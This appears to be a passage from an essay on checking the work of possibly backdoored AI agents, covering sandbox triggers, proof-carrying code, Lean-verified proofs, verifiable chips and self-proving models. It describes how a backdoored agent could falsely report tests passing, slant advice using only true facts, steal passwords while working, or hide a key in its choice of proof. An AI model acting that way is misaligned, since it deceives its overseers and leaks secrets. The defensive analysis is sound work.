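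The company could also set the sandbox's clock to a day on which it has already tested the model, much as a power reset keeps a chip's counter within the tested range. The agent would then never see 2027-01-01 on the clock, but it might still find the date in a log or a package description. A wrong clock can also break logins and security certificates, which expire at set times. Some tasks need the real date, such as investigating a fault that began on 1 January 2027.

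The other hardware defences don't work well for agents either. A fresh session clears the context, as a power reset clears a counter, but the trigger returns as soon as the agent reads the same file again. Reordering the agent's steps is rarely possible, because each step usually depends on the result of the one before.

The company also doesn't know which names or dates to hide. An attacker could choose a trigger more general than a single word, such as the agent working on code that handles payments. Placeholders could disguise every name in that code, but an agent assigned to fix a payment error still needs context that shows the code handles payments.

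## Whether results can be checked without trusting their producer

An operator who can't find a backdoor or block its trigger can still check the model's work. This helps most when a result is hard to produce but easy to check. Suppose an untrusted program returns the factorization 1,022,117 = 1,009 × 1,013. Finding these factors by trying the prime numbers in order takes 169 divisions. Checking them takes one multiplication, which is just as reliable if the program has a backdoor.

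In general, let x be the task, y the claimed result and π a certificate, meaning any extra information that helps with the check. A checker V is sound if

V(x, y, π) = accept ⇒ y is a correct result for x,

whatever y and π are. This is a guarantee, and the weights are outside its trusted computing base. What remains inside is the checker, the computer it runs on and the definition of "correct". The definition is easy to get wrong. If the task is only to find two whole numbers whose product is 1,022,117, then 1 × 1,022,117 passes. Soundness also doesn't help if the producer returns nothing.

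### Programs that come with a proof

In the 1990s, researchers applied this idea to code from strangers. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, wanted an operating system to run such code inside its own most privileged part, without slowing it down by checking every memory access. They proposed proof-carrying code, a program that comes with a formal proof that it obeys a published safety policy. A 1997 paper by Necula, *Proof-Carrying Code*, divides the process into three stages:

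1. Certification: the producer compiles the program and proves that it obeys the policy.
2. Validation: the consumer, who will run the code, computes a formula from the code itself. If the formula is true, the code is safe. The consumer then checks that the supplied proof really proves this formula.
3. Execution: the consumer runs the code as often as it likes, with no further checks.

Necula and Lee give the example of a table in which each entry has a tag and a data word. A program may read both parts of its own entry, but may change the data only if the tag isn't zero. Suppose a program reads the tag, stops if it is zero and otherwise writes the data. The formula for this program is

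may read tag ∧ (tag ≠ 0 ⇒ may write data),

which follows directly from the policy. If the programmer leaves out the test, the formula demands permission to write in every case. The policy doesn't give that permission, so no valid proof exists. Changing the code after certification changes the formula, so the old proof normally fails. If it still passes, the changed code is safe too.

Necula and Lee tested the method on packet filters, small programs that select network traffic. Each filter's proof had to be checked only once, which took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the filters then ran faster than filters made safe by other methods. Producing the proofs was harder than checking them. It was automatic for these filters, but Necula and Lee warned that it can't be fully automatic in general. A language model could now write many such proofs, and even a backdoored model couldn't get a false proof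 past a sound checker.

A proof of memory safety would let the software company completely rule out one planted weakness, a missing check on an input's length. Without that check, an attacker can reach memory outside the input, and code that allows this has no valid proof. The proof would not rule out a login program that accepts a second password, like Thompson's, because that program uses only memory it is allowed to use. Ruling out that backdoor requires somebody to write a policy about who may log in.

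### Checking each compiler run

Compilers have an unusually clear definition of correctness, since the executable should do what the source specifies. Proving that a compiler always achieves this is very hard, and every change to the compiler means redoing the proof. *Translation Validation* (Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman, 1998) proposed checking each run instead. An analyser compares the source with the compiler's output and produces either a proof that they match or a counterexample in which they behave differently. A separate checker examines the proof, and the checker can be simple enough for people to verify almost by reading its code.

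*Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler* (Necula, 2000) presents such a validator for the GNU C compiler and tests it on real programs, including the Linux kernel. The validator made compilation four times slower. It raised few false alarms for most of the compiler's optimisations, but for some it wrongly flagged about 10% of the functions.

A validator that compared the original source with the final executable should catch an attack like Thompson's, because the extra password changes what the program does. Necula's version compares the program before and after each of the compiler's internal steps, so it could miss code that an attacker adds outside those steps. The validator also has to be built with a compiler that the attacker hasn't altered.

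The same approach could work for the model compilers that Clifford and colleagues attacked. The compiled program should compute the same function as the model's weights, so a validator could compare the two even though nobody can specify what the weights should be. But the validator would have to allow for small rounding differences, which Wang and colleagues' backdoor exploits.

### Seventeen million lines of Lean

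On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, and it consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs in enough detail that a program, called the kernel, can check every step. The next day, the communities behind Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified that the proof was correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

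The people checking the proof didn't have to understand it first. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a guide for human readers. Two days after the release, the guide was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen statements that it didn't prove.

The certification rests on four findings:

1. Experts had carefully vetted Mathlib's formal statement of the hypothesis.
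2. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's files without errors, and all got the same exported proof.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in those files is exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted the exported proof.

The proof was large but quick to check. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that the export takes up about 62 gigabytes. An independent checker called nanoda accepted it in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and another, con-leche, took just over three minutes on 64. Sutherland also checked for cheating and found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, with no extra assumptions, and that all 8,322 Mathlib files were identical to the official ones.

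### Whether the statement is the right one

A checker confirms that a proof proves a certain formal statement, but people must decide whether that is the statement they wanted. For the Riemann hypothesis, this was fairly easy. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described Mathlib's version the year before. It applies to every complex number s and amounts to

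ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ −2, −4, −6, … and s ≠ 1 ⇒ the real part of s is 1/2,

where ζ is the Riemann zeta function. A mathematician can compare this line and the definitions behind it with a textbook, and whoever wrote the proof had no influence over it.

Other statements are easier to get wrong. The blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but is false because it allows all the numbers to be zero. That mistake would at least prevent any proof from compiling, but a different one could make a hard theorem trivial. Some statements are also very long. In a recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the theorem means. The post's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the relevant definitions.

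Sometimes the formal theorem differs from the one in the paper. OpenAI released Lean code with about 290 mathematics papers in October 2026. According to Xena, the code for around 38 of them doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did.

A correct formal proof doesn't show that the written argument beside it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, doesn't follow the argument in the accompanying text. Similarly, if an agent supplies verified code with an explanation, the company using the agent can rely only on the code.

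### Faults in proof checkers

Lean's kernel is in the trusted computing base, and it has had faults. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance, that the kernel had accepted. De Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) attributes the error to a missing check in how the kernel handled certain complicated data types. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving a report that pinned down the bug.

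The false proof also passed nanoda, a checker that a different programmer had written in a different language. That copy of nanoda was a week old and happened to have an unrelated bug, which its developers had already fixed. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its programmer had copied that part of the design.

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, concludes that independent checkers may not be worth much. He knew of no case in which one had caught an error that got past a kernel, and he would rather make the kernel smaller so that less can go wrong in it. But two days later, de Moura reported that an AI system from OpenAI had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that the independent checker nanoda caught all of them. These mistakes came from a deliberate search, so they don't show how often a second checker would catch an error in ordinary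 use. Still, an attacker now needs a proof that exploits a bug in each checker, and the Collatz proof would have failed against an up-to-date nanoda.

Lean's display can be wrong even when its kernel is right. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows Lean displaying check marks beside a nonsensical proof because of a bug in how it splits text. The bug was outside the kernel, but it would have fooled anyone who looked only at the check marks. It affected version 4.33.1, which Sutherland used to compile the Riemann proof, so it is more valuable that nanoda, which doesn't run on Lean, also checked the exported proof.

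Lean's developers have also started to prove that checkers are correct. De Moura reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that con-leche comes with a proof that it accepts only mathematics consistent with standard set theory, as long as the set theory behind the proof is consistent. This assumption matters because Lean's logic is slightly stronger than ordinary set theory. Bresolin and Mamino state in *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (2026) that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when set theory remains consistent after adding infinitely many strongly inaccessible cardinals, which are very large infinite numbers.

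A bug in the compiler or the computer could still make con-leche give a wrong answer, so the developers translated it from Lean into Rust as a second checker called con-ron. An error in Lean's compiler is unlikely to appear in Rust's too. Running the checks on several people's machines similarly protects against faulty hardware.

Claude remains a possible common cause of failure. It helped to find the Riemann proof and, under close human supervision, wrote con-leche and its correctness proof. Sutherland and Rubinstein both used Claude Code to run their checks, and a backdoored agent could report "pass" without running anything. The certification doesn't depend on any such report, because anyone can download the exported proof, compare its hash with the published one and run nanoda without an AI agent. The danger is hypothetical so far. Breitner, who supervised the work on con-leche, has seen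 no AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody told it to (*Riemann con leche*, 2026).

### Chips that prove their results

Proofs can also let a buyer use a fast chip from a factory it doesn't trust. In *Verifiable ASICs* (2016), Wahby, Howald and colleagues pair such a chip with a slower one from a trusted factory. (An ASIC is a chip designed for one job.) The fast chip, called the prover, does the computation and then answers random questions about it. The slower chip, called the verifier, can check the answers with much less work than the computation itself would take.

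The central technique is the sum-check protocol. Suppose the prover claims that the four values of g(a, b) = 3ab + a + 2, with a and b each 0 or 1, add up to 13. The check goes like this:

1. The prover adds up the two cases for b and sends the result as a formula in a, p(a) = 5a + 4. The verifier checks that p(0) + p(1) = 4 + 9 = 13.
2. The verifier picks a random value for a, say 7. Since p(7) = 39, g(7, 0) and g(7, 1) should add up to 39.
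3. The prover sends g(7, b) as a formula in b, q(b) = 21b + 9. The verifier checks that q(0) + q(1) = 9 + 30 = 39.
4. The verifier picks a random value for b, say 5, and computes g(7, 5) = 114 itself. This matches q(5) = 114, so it accepts.

A prover that claimed a total of 14 would have to send a wrong formula in the first step. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the wrong formula almost certainly gives the wrong value at the random value a. The prover then has to keep sending wrong formulas, and the verifier finds the mismatch in the last step. If there are 2^61 possible random values, the chance that the false total goes undetected is about one in 10^18. The verifier saves work because 30 variables produce about a billion terms to add up but require only 30 rounds.

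The chips compute in a series of layers of additions and multiplications. The protocol starts from the claimed output and turns a claim about each layer into a claim about the layer before it, until it reaches the inputs, which the verifier knows.

Producing the proof takes much more work than doing the computation alone, so the method is worthwhile only if the two chips together outperform the trusted chip doing the whole job. Wahby and colleagues found that they could for some real computations, including one used in cryptography. The untrusted chip has to be many years more advanced than the trusted one, and the computation has to be large, highly parallel and made up mostly of additions and multiplications. The comparison also leaves out some preparation that trusted hardware must do in advance.

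A proof of this kind could show that a chip had run the company's chosen weights correctly, but it wouldn't reveal a backdoor in them, because running the weights correctly includes running any backdoor they contain.

### Models that prove their answers

It would be more useful for the model to prove that its answer is right. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues trained small models to do this in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024). Their test task was to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both. For 84 and 60, the answer is 12. The model also supplies two more numbers, −2 and 3, and a short program checks that

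- 12 divides both 84 and 60
- −2 × 84 + 3 × 60 = 12.

Suppose a model claims that 12 is the greatest common divisor of 84 and 60, and supplies the equation 3 × 60 − 2 × 84 = 12 as proof. A program can check that the equation holds and that 12 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both 84 and 60 must also divide the left side of the equation, and therefore 12, so no common divisor can be larger than 12. This kind of check rejects wrong answers on every input, while an accuracy score measures only average performance. If a backdoor made the model give a wrong answer for one particular pair of numbers, the program would reject it.

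The model still has to learn to write the proofs. After training on examples of accepted proofs, it gave a correct answer with a valid proof about 60% of the time, although almost 99% of its answers were correct. Rewarding the model whenever the checker accepted its proof raised the rate to about 78%. Training examples that showed the intermediate steps raised it to about 96%. An operator would have to discard the unproved answers or check them in another way, even though most of them are right.

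### Planted weaknesses in generated code

An agent's ordinary work rarely comes with such a check. A company usually relies on tests, which can miss a planted weakness.

In November 2025, the security firm CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from China, wrote code with security vulnerabilities in 19% of cases when the request contained nothing politically sensitive. The rate rose to 27.2% when the request mentioned that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, although the location has no bearing on how to write secure code. The model also built a working website for a Uyghur community centre, but the site didn't check whether visitors were allowed to see its pages of user data.

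CrowdStrike didn't show that anyone planted this behaviour, and thought deliberate sabotage unlikely. It suggested that the behaviour might be an unintended side effect of training the model to follow the Chinese government's political line. CrowdStrike also tried many phrases, and 27.2% was among the highest rates, so chance may explain part of the increase.

The baseline would make a planted weakness hard to recognise. If a backdoor had the effect of the Tibet phrase, finding one vulnerable program would multiply the odds that the backdoor had fired by only about 1.4 (27.2 ÷ 19). The company could detect such a change only if it guessed the phrase and compared many programs. An attacker can exploit an accidental weakness as easily as a planted one, so the cause makes no difference to the company's customers.

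The company could ask for proofs where they matter most, such as for the program that limits which sites the agent can reach. That program is small and its rules are easy to state, so an agent could write it along with a proof that it enforces them. Proving that a whole product works correctly would require a complete definition of how it should behave, which few companies have.

### Results without a complete specification

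Nobody can write a complete definition of a correct research summary or correct advice. Suppose an agent summarises 20 studies of a software library, four of which found serious faults. A checker could confirm that every quotation is accurate and every figure matches its source, but a summary that left out the four studies would still pass. The company using the agent could require it to mention all 20, but the agent could then describe the four as minor, and no formal rule defines how much weight they deserve.

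A backdoored model has even more freedom when it gives advice. If the company asks which of three libraries to use, there may be good reasons for each. The model can recommend the one that the attacker controls and support it entirely with true statements. The company can check each fact, but someone knowledgeable still has to judge the recommendation, and that may take almost as long as doing the research.

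### What the agent did along the way

Even a perfect check of the result doesn't cover what the agent did while producing it. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be just as valid if the model had copied somebody's passwords while searching for it. The company therefore still needs its sandbox and network limits while the agent works.

Checking can also be dangerous, because Lean files can contain programs that run during compilation. The Xena post describes putting 13 million lines of AI-generated Lean, which Anthropic had asked its author to look at, in a sandbox first because such code could in theory delete all the files on the computer. The Lean and Mathlib communities ran their final checks on an exported copy of the Riemann proof that contains only data.

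A valid certificate can also be a covert channel. A checker accepts many proofs of the same theorem, and the model could encode the company's release key in its choice among them. If the company keeps the proof private and publishes only the checker's verdict, outsiders learn at most one bit from it.
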